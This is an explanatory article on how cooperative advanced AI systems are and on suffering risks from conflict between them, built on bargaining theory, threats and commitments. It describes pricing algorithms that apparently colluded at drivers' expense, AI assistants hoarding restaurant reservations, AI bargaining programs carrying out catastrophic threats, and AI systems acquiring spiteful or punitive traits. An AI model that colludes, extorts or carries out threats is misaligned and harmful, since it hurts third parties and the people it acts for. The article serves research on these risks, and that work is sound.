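# Cooperativeness of advanced AI systems and the prevention of suffering caused by conflict

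## What do cooperation, conflict and suffering risk mean for AI systems?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, cooperativeness means roughly how able and willing a system is to reach outcomes that benefit everyone involved when its aims partly conflict with theirs. The other parties may be people, companies, states or other AI systems. Cooperativeness has become a practical concern because companies and governments now give tasks to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites agents that were already trading million-dollar assets and others that were recommending actions to commanders in battle. Such agents meet other agents, and where their goals differ they have to compete, bargain or fight.

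Most failures of cooperation waste time or money, but some researchers worry that very powerful AI systems could fail to reach a deal and then fight, or carry out threats, in ways that cause suffering on an enormous scale. They call such a possibility an s-risk, short for suffering risk. The argument for taking it seriously relies heavily on game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. A small dispute is enough to introduce most of the game theory involved.

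### A dispute over 100 units

Two agents, A and B, want the same resource, which is worth 100 to each of them. It could be land, computing power or money. They can divide it or fight over it. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes everything. Each side also loses 10 from fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth ½ × 100 − 10 = 40 to each.

Suppose A proposes to keep x and leave 100 − x for B. A does better than in a fight if x is above 40. B does better if 100 − x is above 40, so x must be below 60. Any division that gives A between 40 and 60 is therefore better for both than fighting, except that at each end point one side is indifferent. This set of deals is the bargaining range.

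The range is 20 units wide because that is the two sides' combined loss from fighting. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth V, A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting causes losses of a to A and b to B, whoever wins. A then expects pV − a from fighting and B expects (1 − p)V − b, so both can accept any share for A from pV − a to pV + b, a range of width a + b. Better odds for A move the range without changing its width. If A wins seven times in ten, it runs from 60 to 80. Larger losses widen the range. At even odds, if each side would lose 30 by fighting, both prefer any division between 20 and 80 to a fight. A more destructive fight therefore leaves more deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but it also increases what they lose together if they fail to reach one.

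The example assumes that both agents agree on the odds, that they can cut the resource at any point, and that each values a coin flip for 100 at 50. (An agent that dislikes gambling would accept somewhat less than 40 to avoid the fight, which widens the range.)

This way of thinking comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from the puzzle that wars are costly but keep happening. Powell (2006) explained the puzzle with a shrinking pie. Fighting destroys resources, so some division of the original pie would usually have given each side more than it gets by fighting. In the dispute between A and B, the pie shrinks from 100 to 80. If they fight anyway, the result is a bargaining failure, an outcome worse for both than some deal they could have made. Political scientists mostly attribute these failures to private information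 and the inability to make binding promises.

### Mixed motives, threats and commitments

The dispute is a mixed-motive interaction, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Each unit A gains in the division is a unit B loses, but both want to save the 20 units that a fight would destroy. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places such cases in a broad middle ground between pure common interest, as among teammates, and pure conflicting interest, as in chess.

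Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some common interest. With three players, at least two usually have something to cooperate on. Yet much of the fame of AI research comes from chess, Go and two-player poker, which are all games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword and found that when machine learning papers cited multi-agent work, around 10 to 15% of the citations were to work on pure conflict, against 2% for economics papers. The method was rough and the count is from 2020, but the gap is large.

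A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from the fight to an even split is a Pareto improvement because A and B each go from 40 to 50, but moving from an even split to 55–45 is not, because B loses 5. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. Every division of the full 100 units lies on it, however unfair, including 90–10, which B would rather fight than accept.

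Conflict here means an interaction in which the parties use up or destroy value by fighting or carrying out threats instead of settling. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that falls short of the Pareto frontier. In their sense, an overfished lake counts as a conflict even if nobody meant any harm.

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party, at some cost to oneself, unless that party meets a demand. Suppose A and B can divide 100 peacefully or fight and get 40 each, and A announces that it will fight unless it gets 59. B would rather accept the remaining 41 than fight. But B can also reason that if it firmly offers an even split, A will back down, because A would rather have 50 than fight for 40. The threat therefore works only if B believes that A would carry it out against its own interest.

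A can create that belief with a credible commitment, which binds its future behaviour in a way that B can verify and has reason to believe. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which change what an agent gains from each option, such as a penalty for breaking one's word, from "hard" devices, which remove options altogether, as when an invading army burns its boats.

Promises need commitment as much as threats do. Suppose A and B cannot divide the resource and agree to toss a coin for it. Before the toss, each expects 50, which is more than the 40 each expects from a fight. After the toss, the loser has nothing and could still expect 40 from a fight, so the toss resolves the dispute only if something binds the loser in advance. The best-known illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would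 be better off if both cooperated. Better information does not help, because the players already know everything relevant. But if one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other player's best choice is to cooperate.

AI systems may be able to make commitments that people cannot. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to follow instructions that outsiders can audit. Such commitments could make many good deals possible, but they could also let two systems lock in incompatible demands. If A and B each commit to taking 60 of 100 available units, they cannot both get what they demand, and conflict follows.

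### When a conflict is a suffering risk

Most conflicts are nowhere near being s-risks, and the fight between A and B need not make anyone suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by Althaus and Gloor, reserves the term for events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Such amounts are far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far, and large even compared with the suffering we should expect in the future anyway. This definition presupposes a future with vastly more minds than have ever lived, which is why the essay discusses space colonisation at length.

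The essay also distinguishes s-risks from existential risks, which would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its example is a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Humanity survives and civilisation flourishes, so the event is not an existential catastrophe, but it causes suffering on an unprecedented scale.

In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni divides s-risks into three kinds by source. Incidental s-risks are unintended side effects of pursuing some large goal, agential s-risks come from powerful agents causing harm on purpose, and natural s-risks arise without any agent. Conflict matters mostly for the agential kind. Althaus and Gloor describe the basic mechanism, in which a side without compassion can extort a compassionate one by threatening to create suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since said it believes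 several agential s-risks are among the largest in expectation, and that designing AI systems to be more cooperative is one of the most promising ways to address them.

Althaus and Gloor anticipate the objection that their scenarios are speculative, perhaps extremely so. They reply that many different routes lead to astronomical suffering, so the chance that at least one occurs may be fairly high even if each is improbable. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument includes no probability estimate for any single route, and a long list of scenarios adds little if each has a probability close to zero.

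### What a system can do and what it tends to do

"More cooperative" can mean more capable of cooperating or more disposed to cooperate. Cooperative capability is the ability to find, agree on and keep mutually beneficial deals, whatever the agent wants. Cooperative disposition is a lasting tendency to seek mutual benefit and to avoid harming others when interests clash. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that funds work in this area, draws this distinction in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals. The propensities, or dispositions, it lists include vengefulness, attachment to a particular idea of fairness, and spite, which is a preference for frustrating the preferences of others even to one's own detriment.

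Cooperative capabilities can be dangerous in an agent that lacks a cooperative disposition. Dafoe and colleagues group these capabilities into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. They point out that much of this also serves coercion. Understanding someone includes knowing where they are vulnerable, and an agent that can make believable promises can usually make believable threats. In the 100-unit dispute, if A knows that B expects exactly 40 from a fight, and A can visibly commit to a demand, A can demand 59 and get it. That deal is lopsided, though still peaceful. But the same skills would also let A threaten something B cares about far more than the resource, and then there is no obvious limit to what A can demand. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant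 Capabilities* warns applicants that many of these capabilities are dual-use.

The opposite combination also fails. If A wants an even split and would honour it but cannot prove this, B cannot distinguish A from an agent that would take its 50 units and use them to prepare the next attack. B may well refuse the split or strike first.

A cooperative disposition is also different from simple generosity. An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma invites others to exploit it, and the Foundation doubts that anyone would deploy such an agent in most real settings. It is not always obvious which traits are cooperative. The Foundation names punitiveness, for example, as a trait that can help or hurt depending on context. Contracts work partly because each party exposes itself to punishment if it breaks them, so some readiness to punish supports cooperation. But an agent that punishes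 too readily or too harshly will start conflicts and make them worse.

### Three ways for a group of AI systems to fail

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how closely their goals align.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal and still fail to reach it. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which cars pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the experimenters chose conflicting rules on purpose, the result provides little evidence of how often such failures would happen in practice. It does show that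 two agents with the same goal can get in each other's way even when each is competent by local standards.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any case in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate although we would want them to. Their example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone's assistant does it, nobody can get a table. Such a situation is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all lose if none cooperates.

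Collusion is unwanted cooperation that harms people outside the group. In 2017 many German petrol stations began to adopt algorithms that set prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues report research that found adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude at drivers' expense. The evidence is indirect because it comes from margins rather than any observed agreement between the algorithms, but such collusion would not need an explicit agreement.

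Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these problems stem from what the agents want, and greater capability could make the results worse. A measure that helps agents make deals with one another may also prevent conflict in one setting but enable collusion in another.

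### Where the research came from

This subject combines two lines of work that began with different worries. The older writing on s-risks came from people whose main moral concern was suffering. Althaus and Gloor credit Brian Tomasik, who wrote about astronomical future suffering in 2013, with more or less coining the term. They wrote little about bargaining in their own 2016 essay. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, brought bargaining into this work by applying Fearon's question about states to AI systems powerful enough to transform society.

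*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* appeared in December of the same year. Most of its authors worked at the AI company DeepMind, and their examples were self-driving cars merging in heavy traffic, countries preparing badly for pandemics, and global commerce. They argued for the field without relying on s-risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which later published the report by Hammond and colleagues, started with a $15 million grant from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry.

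The Center on Long-Term Risk has since narrowed its focus. According to its *Research* page, two agendas cover most of its current work, though the page still describes the 2020 agenda as influential. One is about personas, bundles of correlated traits that a language model can express as a single character, and in particular how malicious ones arise. The other is about safe Pareto improvements, which DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes as changes to the way agents bargain that make all parties better off, whatever their original strategies were.

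Many people who work on cooperation between AI systems have no particular interest in s-risks. Some want markets to stay competitive or traffic to flow, and others worry about accidents among large numbers of interacting agents. Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences are among the backers of a $10 million fund in 2026 for research on such accidents, according to the grants site Granted AI's *Cooperative AI Foundation 2026 Research Grants for Multi-Agent AI Safety*. People worried about s-risks mostly benefit from this, because they can draw on much more work than they could produce alone. But experiments on petrol prices or restaurant bookings were not designed to test how powerful agents would handle threats, so applying their results to that question requires a further argument.

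## How could a conflict between AI systems cause severe suffering?

Threats are the way researchers most often discuss conflict leading to severe suffering. Suppose one party cares about preventing suffering, and another threatens to cause it unless its demands are met. If the first party refuses, the second may carry out the threat, even if neither enjoys cruelty. The essay *Research priorities for preventing threats* counts threats, whether made for extortion or in an escalating conflict, among the most plausible ways an s-risk could occur.

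### From a demand to an executed threat

*Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with a simple case about money. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from him and threatens to press the button if he refuses. If Bob pays, he keeps $9,000. If he refuses and Alice presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500. If he refuses and she backs down, both keep their $10,000.

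If only this encounter matters, Bob should pay when he thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to press the button if he refuses, because a 10% chance of losing $10,000 is as bad on average as losing $1,000. Now suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses. She gains $1,000 when he pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, so she profits on average if he pays more than a third of the time.

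But this calculation leaves out that if Bob pays, others learn that threatening him works, so paying may cost him far more than $1,000. He may therefore announce in advance that he never pays, as the United States does with terrorists' ransom demands. If Alice commits to pressing the button and Bob commits to refusing before either learns of the other's commitment, she presses it. Both end up worse off than if she had never made the threat.

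AI systems could carry out a catastrophic threat with less chance to reconsider, because a program follows its instructions where a person might hesitate. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two agents negotiating over which values to build into a successor system. Each submits a program that bargains on its behalf. One program demands 50% and the other demands 80%. Because these demands are incompatible, the second agent's program sets off a doomsday device.

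### Why a threatener aims at what the target values most

Alice cannot destroy more money than Bob has, which limits what she can extract from him. But Bob may care about more than money. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill on how good the long-run future might be, describes a case in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

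A threatener wants to do as much harm as possible, by the target's own standards, relative to what she loses herself. With the button, Alice does 20 times as much damage to Bob as to herself. Suppose that for the same $500 she could do something Bob considers as bad as losing $1 million. He would then have reason to pay her $1,000 even if he thought there was only a 1-in-500 chance that she would go through with it. She could also demand much more. Threateners therefore have an incentive to find the outcome that is worst for the target relative to the resources needed to bring it about, and if the target cares deeply about suffering, that outcome may well be suffering.

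Compassion makes an agent vulnerable to threats to harm others. In the preface to its December 2019 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

Forethought points out that if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority who do care could bargain with them to improve it and would need to offer little in return. But the same indifference means that a party would also give up little by threatening to mistreat digital minds. Whether a deal is trade or extortion depends on what the indifferent party would have done without it. A deal to stop running suffering minds is a trade if the party would have run them anyway because they do useful work, and extortion if it would run them only to get something in return for stopping.

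An executed threat can also leave the world in a worse state than total destruction. If a war destroys everything Bob values and leaves nothing good or bad, he would value the result at zero, but a threatener who creates suffering can bring the value below zero. Suppose a future civilisation spends a share f of its resources on executed threats and the rest on good things, and that each unit spent on threats creates k times as much bad as it would otherwise have created good. The net value is then (1 − f) − kf, which is zero when f = 1/(1 + k). If k is 1, the civilisation has to spend half its resources on executed threats before the bad cancels the good, but if k is 99, it has to spend only 1%.

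Forethought's worry depends on k being large, and the essay offers three reasons why it might be:

- On some moral views, suffering matters more than happiness.
- On others, the value of good things has a ceiling but the badness of bad things does not.
- Some bad things may simply cost less to produce than any good that would make up for them.

The essay concludes that threats could make some otherwise promising futures "worse than extinction". It says that it is not based on a close study of threats, and it does not estimate f or k. Little public work on threats exists, partly because researchers worry that spreading ideas about threats could make threats more likely.

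Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought notes that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

### Revenge, punishment and by-products

Conflict can also lead to suffering through retaliation, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats as comparably worrying to extortion. The ability to retaliate deters threats. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to him, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs Alice $2,500, so she profits only if Bob gives in more than five times in seven. But if deterrence fails, they both press their buttons and the damage is greater.

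Retaliation can also start from a mistake. In an overview of its work on multi-agent systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists unreliable observation as a cause of conflict, because an agent may punish a betrayal that never happened. It compares this to the false alarm of a nuclear launch that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced.

Some punishment goes beyond what deterrence requires. DiGiovanni observes that people commonly feel those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer, and that hostility towards outsiders can strengthen this feeling. A dictator with advanced technology could act on it at enormous scale, partly to display power. An AI system might also pick up spiteful or punitive traits from human writing or from its training. Such an agent is more dangerous than an extortionist in one respect, because it wants the suffering for its own sake and no concession is certain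 to satisfy it.

Finally, suffering can be a by-product of fighting, as much of the suffering in human wars has been. DiGiovanni's examples of incidental s-risks include digital minds forced to do computational work and simulations detailed enough to contain sentient beings. In one example that bears directly on conflict, a civilisation might simulate the evolution of other intelligent species to predict them and avoid dangerous encounters, and the simulated creatures might suffer as wild animals do. Parties racing to defeat a rival would probably put less effort into making such simulations painless.

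Suffering caused as a by-product can matter even if it takes up few of a civilisation's resources. A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda pointed out that an intergalactic civilisation that used 0.01% of its resources on programs that suffer could easily exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Still, unlike a threatener, who wants the method that hurts most, a party that causes suffering as a by-product has no reason to maximise it and would presumably switch to a painless method that worked as well.

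### What the largest scenarios assume

The threat scenarios assume that several parties hold significant power. If one AI system or government gains control early and keeps it, it has no rivals worth threatening. DiGiovanni takes seriously the possibility that the first system to win a competition with other AIs will lock in its own goals.

More parties do not necessarily mean more danger. Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that competition between superintelligent AI systems would restrain them, because a system that robs people would lose them if they can flee to a rival. Thompson also argues that even a system without rivals would benefit from leaving people productive. The argument is reasonable for people who produce something, but these incentives would do little to protect minds that a threatener creates in order to hurt them, because those minds cannot leave and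 the threatener does not want their output.

The scenarios also assume that threateners can make their threats believable. It is unclear whether better technology helps with this. For example, Alice and Bob might be programs that can read each other's source code. Alice has no reason to threaten Bob if she sees that he will refuse, but Bob has reason to give in if he sees that she will certainly follow through. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no clear solution even in this idealised case, and notes that it is harder to show commitment to a threat that can be carried out only long after the dispute is over.

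Forethought expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help trade, but doubts that a legal system able to block threats reliably would be both acceptable to everyone and stable. Forethought's companion summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that preventing threats might be quite hard.

Many of the largest scenarios depend on artificial minds being able to suffer, because software can be copied in numbers that biological populations could not easily match. DiGiovanni says the claim that digital minds could suffer is philosophically controversial. If they cannot, the victims would have to be people or animals, and suffering on a cosmic scale would probably require spreading them over many planets.

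The outcome depends both on whether software can suffer and on what Bob, the target of the threat, believes about it. If Bob is sure that software cannot suffer, a threat to torture software will not move him. If he wrongly believes that it can, Alice can extort him, but nobody suffers when she carries out the threat. The worst case is when Bob takes the possibility seriously and the software can in fact suffer.

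All three assumptions are disputed. If some of them are false, conflict could still cause terrible suffering among people and animals, but probably not on the scale that the term "s-risk" implies.

### The case for giving these risks priority

In the 2019 preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk called s-risks from conflict "among the most important, tractable, and neglected" of all s-risks. It cited the Cold War, when strategic threats endangered civilisation, as a precedent, and expected powerful AI to increase the harm that conflict could cause.

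In its later overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that conflict, besides causing suffering, could wipe out humanity directly, make other existential catastrophes more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of what it could achieve. More cooperative AI systems would therefore be valuable on many moral views, though the Center concedes that the case is clearer for people who give special weight to suffering.

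Forethought reaches a similar conclusion while asking what it would take for the future to be close to as good as possible. It considers what a range of moral views imply if executed threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources. It judges a mostly great future likely only on views that combine three features: the total value of a future has a ceiling, goods and bads are added together before the ceiling applies, and bads do not weigh very heavily. On most of the other views it considers, executed threats do serious damage. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires some sacrifice.

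The Center for Reducing Suffering, another research group, claims more broadly that people with virtually any view can agree that reducing s-risks is valuable if all else is equal. That is probably true, but work on s-risks usually takes resources from other problems. For example, researchers who work on threats are not working on pandemics.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else we want from AI. It raises two problems with this argument. The best way to prevent such conflict may be to work on alignment and cooperation in general. And preventing conflict between systems whose alignment has already failed could be harder than preventing that failure.

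Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving agents an extra, meaningless goal to draw threats away from what matters. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) warns that many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks could make things worse.

The claim of neglect is the easiest to support. *'S-risks'*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk was seeking just $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget target. However, DiGiovanni cautions that counting only people with this explicit aim can exaggerate the neglect, because others may do much of the same useful work for different reasons.

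### Would a war between AI systems harm anyone?

Sceptics argue that wars between AI systems with alien values would involve nothing that matters to us. Suppose one system wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. The worst either can threaten is to prevent the production of paperclips or staples, which would cause no suffering.

This is a good argument about that kind of war, although the war could still cause suffering as a by-product. It fails when at least one party cares about sentient beings, because an opponent can then threaten to harm people, animals or digital minds. The party that cares could be a government, an AI system acting faithfully for its users, or a system that picked up some human concerns in training without being fully aligned.

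The reply implies that partial success at giving AI systems human values could create more targets for threats. DiGiovanni also thinks alignment work is unlikely to robustly reduce s-risks, though for other reasons. One is the risk of a near miss, in which a system learns to care about suffering but tries to increase it. A similar error happened on a small and harmless scale at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it maximise such text. But DiGiovanni notes that unaligned AI might be especially willing to start large conflicts, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

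Another objection, that wars end, makes the most extreme scenarios less plausible but does not rule out suffering on a very large scale. Two systems that expected to fight forever would have a strong reason not to start, and a winner could shut down whatever the loser had set running. But one side may misjudge the other, and an s-risk does not require endless suffering, because the total also depends on how many minds suffer and how intensely.

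A threatener also loses something by carrying out a threat. Once Bob has refused, the $500 that Alice spends on pressing the button gets her nothing from him, and she may lose future trade with him and others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that retaliation, including legal prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is somewhat rare today. Most agents also have an interest in suppressing extortion as long as they don't know whether they will make threats or receive them.

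A threatener may still execute a threat at a loss to itself. Doing so can earn it a reputation for ruthlessness, as it sometimes does for members of the mafia, and make its later threats more credible. The threatener may also have committed itself before it knew that the target would refuse. Although everyone benefits when extortion is suppressed, each party would rather leave that work to others. The threatener's losses are still a good reason to expect executed threats to be uncommon. Whether that is reassuring depends on the ratio k, because if k is high enough, even 1% of resources used to execute threats is too much.

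### Should more ordinary catastrophes come first?

Some critics agree that conflict between AI systems could cause severe suffering but question whether preventing it should be a priority. In a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, the editor of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that conflict and threats were the most plausible route to the worst s-risks, because an AI system with no moral concerns would otherwise have little reason to make people suffer rather than let them die. But the editor thought that an AI system indifferent to people was a more likely danger and easier to address with technical work. On this view, the agenda deserves priority only if s-risks matter overwhelmingly more than extinction.

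Another commenter replied that some of the agenda would also help with ordinary safety problems, such as understanding when people come to believe an AI system's commitments. The editor then softened the wording and said the agenda might be quite important for strategy research, but still expected other technical work to do more good.

No reliable estimate exists of how likely such outcomes are. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction, but gives no number or model. DiGiovanni, who argues for reducing s-risks, agrees that the worst ones seem much less likely than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview assumes that catastrophic conflict between AI systems is likely enough to deserve concern, and says that a thorough argument is beyond its scope.

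Without numerical estimates, we can only compare the risks conditionally. Suppose a catastrophic threat were 100 times less likely than extinction, and an equal effort would reduce either risk by the same proportion. Working on the threat would then do as much good as working on extinction only if the outcome were 100 times worse than extinction. People who think preventing intense suffering takes precedence over everything else may readily accept that it would be, but those who see extinction mainly as the loss of an enormous number of happy lives may not.

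Moral uncertainty does not clearly favour prioritising the prevention of either extinction or s-risks. DiGiovanni discusses the argument that we should prevent extinction first, because survivors can reflect further and correct their priorities later. DiGiovanni counters that futures with s-risks also tend to be futures in which human values no longer determine what happens, so nobody could make the correction. If that is right, the chance to correct mistakes later is a reason to prevent both kinds of catastrophe, and the choice between them again depends on how likely each is and how much we can do about it.

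## Why would capable agents fail to strike a deal that all of them prefer?

In the dispute over 100 units, A and B each expect 40 from a fight, so both do better with any division that gives A between 40 and 60. Fearon showed that such a range exists under fairly weak conditions, and argued that many familiar explanations of war fail because they don't account for it. Saying that both sides expected to gain from fighting, or that no higher authority stopped them, doesn't explain why they didn't settle in advance and avoid the losses.

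Fearon found two convincing explanations. The parties may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to bind themselves to a deal. He thought a third explanation, that some stakes cannot be divided, was possible but weaker.

He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who start wars that mostly harm other people, though he thought the second group very important in practice. AI systems could raise a similar problem, since their owners might not bear all the losses from a conflict. Suppose A's owner bears only 2 of the 10 units that A's side loses by fighting. The owner then expects 48 from a fight, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 40–60 to 48–60. A deal is still available, so something else has to explain why the parties fail to reach one.

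### Private information

Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A weak B has an even chance of winning and expects 40 from a fight, as before. A strong B wins with probability 0.8 and expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. A makes a single offer, and B accepts it if it is at least as good as fighting.

If A offers 70, both types accept and A keeps 30. If A offers 40, a weak B accepts and A keeps 60, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected payoff of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If B is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth 60(1 − q) + 10q = 60 − 50q to A, which is more than 30 whenever q is below 0.6.

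At q = 0.3, the low offer is worth 45 to A, so A makes it, and a fight follows 30% of the time. A makes no mistake in accepting a 30% chance of losing 20 for a 70% chance of gaining 30. But when they fight, B expects 70 and A expects 10, so both would have preferred a split of 75 for B and 25 for A.

A is more careful when a fight would be more destructive. If each side lost 30 instead of 10, A would make the low offer only when q was below one third. A would still gamble at any loss below 80 if it thought a strong B was unlikely enough. If each side lost 80, even a strong B would expect nothing from a fight and would accept an offer of nothing, so A would have no reason to gamble.

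A can also be wrong about B's resolve, meaning how much B is willing to lose. Suppose both sides know that the odds are even, but A can't tell whether the damage to B from fighting would be 10 or 40. B then expects to get either 40 or 10 from a fight. If A offers 10 instead of 40, it again gains 30 if B accepts and loses 20 if B fights, so it takes the risk if the chance that B would fight is below 0.6. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon used this kind of case against him, because A and B agree about their strength and may still fight.

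A strong B can't convince A just by saying that it is strong. A weak B would gain 30 if A believed the same statement, so it would say the same thing, and A would learn nothing. In Fearon's model, announcements that don't directly change either side's payoffs leave the risk of war essentially unchanged. His main example is July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. Germany's chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. As a result, Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until late in the crisis.

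To convince A that it is strong, B has to do something that a weak B would not dare to do. Mobilising troops can work because it creates a real danger of war, which a strong party fears less. B may therefore have to risk a fight to show that it would win. Reputation can also be a reason to fight. Fearon notes that a small group may fight a losing war so that others see it as hard to subdue.

An agent can also lose an advantage by proving that it has one. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia would not have believed a mere claim about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI system whose advantage in a conflict was an undisclosed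 software vulnerability would have the same problem, because the other side could repair the vulnerability once it had seen the proof.

When both sides are optimistic about winning, the bargaining range can disappear. If A and B each believe they would win the original fight with probability 0.8, each wants at least 70, and no division of 100 satisfies both. In that dispute, the range disappears once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2. Fearon points out that fully rational agents should not disagree this much, because agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, and A should take B's confidence as evidence that B knows something. He attributes disagreements that arise only because the world is complex to limited reasoning ability. AI systems could have such disagreements too, for instance if their developers trained them differently and neither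 had seen the relevant weapons used.

In *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Similarly, in the example with q = 0.3, A makes the same offer every time, and whether a fight follows depends on which kind of B it happens to face.

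### Shifting power and first strikes

Sometimes the parties know everything relevant and still cannot keep a deal. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide now and another 100 later. A fight now would settle both divisions and leave each side 10 units worse off. A would win that fight with probability 0.9, but if they wait, B will become stronger and A's chance of winning will fall to 0.3.

If they fight now, A can expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 and B can expect 10. If they stay at peace, A can get at most 100 in the first period. In the second period, B expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a fight, so it won't accept less than 60 in a deal, which leaves at most 40 for A. Peace is therefore worth at most 140 to A, less than the 170 it expects from fighting now, so A attacks.

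Both would prefer a deal in which A took 100 now and 75 later, because A would get 175 instead of 170 and B would get 25 instead of 10. But once B is strong, it can get 60 in the second period by fighting, so it has no reason to honour a promise to accept 25. A knows this in advance, so it can't rely on B's promise even if it is sincere.

A smaller shift would leave room for a deal that B would keep. If A's chance fell only to 0.6, A could hope for as much as 70 in the second period, and peace could match the 170 that A expects from fighting.

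This is Fearon's account of preventive war, a war that a declining power starts before its rival grows stronger. In his analysis, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state succeeds. The numerical example suggests that a state about to fall far behind could prefer to fight while it still had a good chance of winning, because its rival might have no believable way to promise restraint once ahead. The same reasoning would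 apply to two AI systems if one expected to gain capabilities much faster than the other.

An advantage to striking first can also prevent a deal. In the earlier example of a single division of 100, where fighting costs each side 10, suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7. A and B would each expect 60 from a surprise attack. A peaceful division would have to give each of them at least 60 to remove the temptation to attack, but there is only 100 to divide. Both would still prefer an even split to fighting, but neither can trust the other to respect it. If the first attacker's chance of winning were only 0.55, each would expect 45 from attacking first, and any division that gave A between 45 and 55 would hold.

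Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because the victim of a successful ambush cannot retaliate. He doubts that first-strike advantages among states have often been large enough to rule out every stable peace. Even in 1914, when leaders apparently had extreme views of these advantages, they did not reason that peace was unsustainable. He thinks such advantages usually narrow the range of stable settlements and so make the other causes of war more dangerous.

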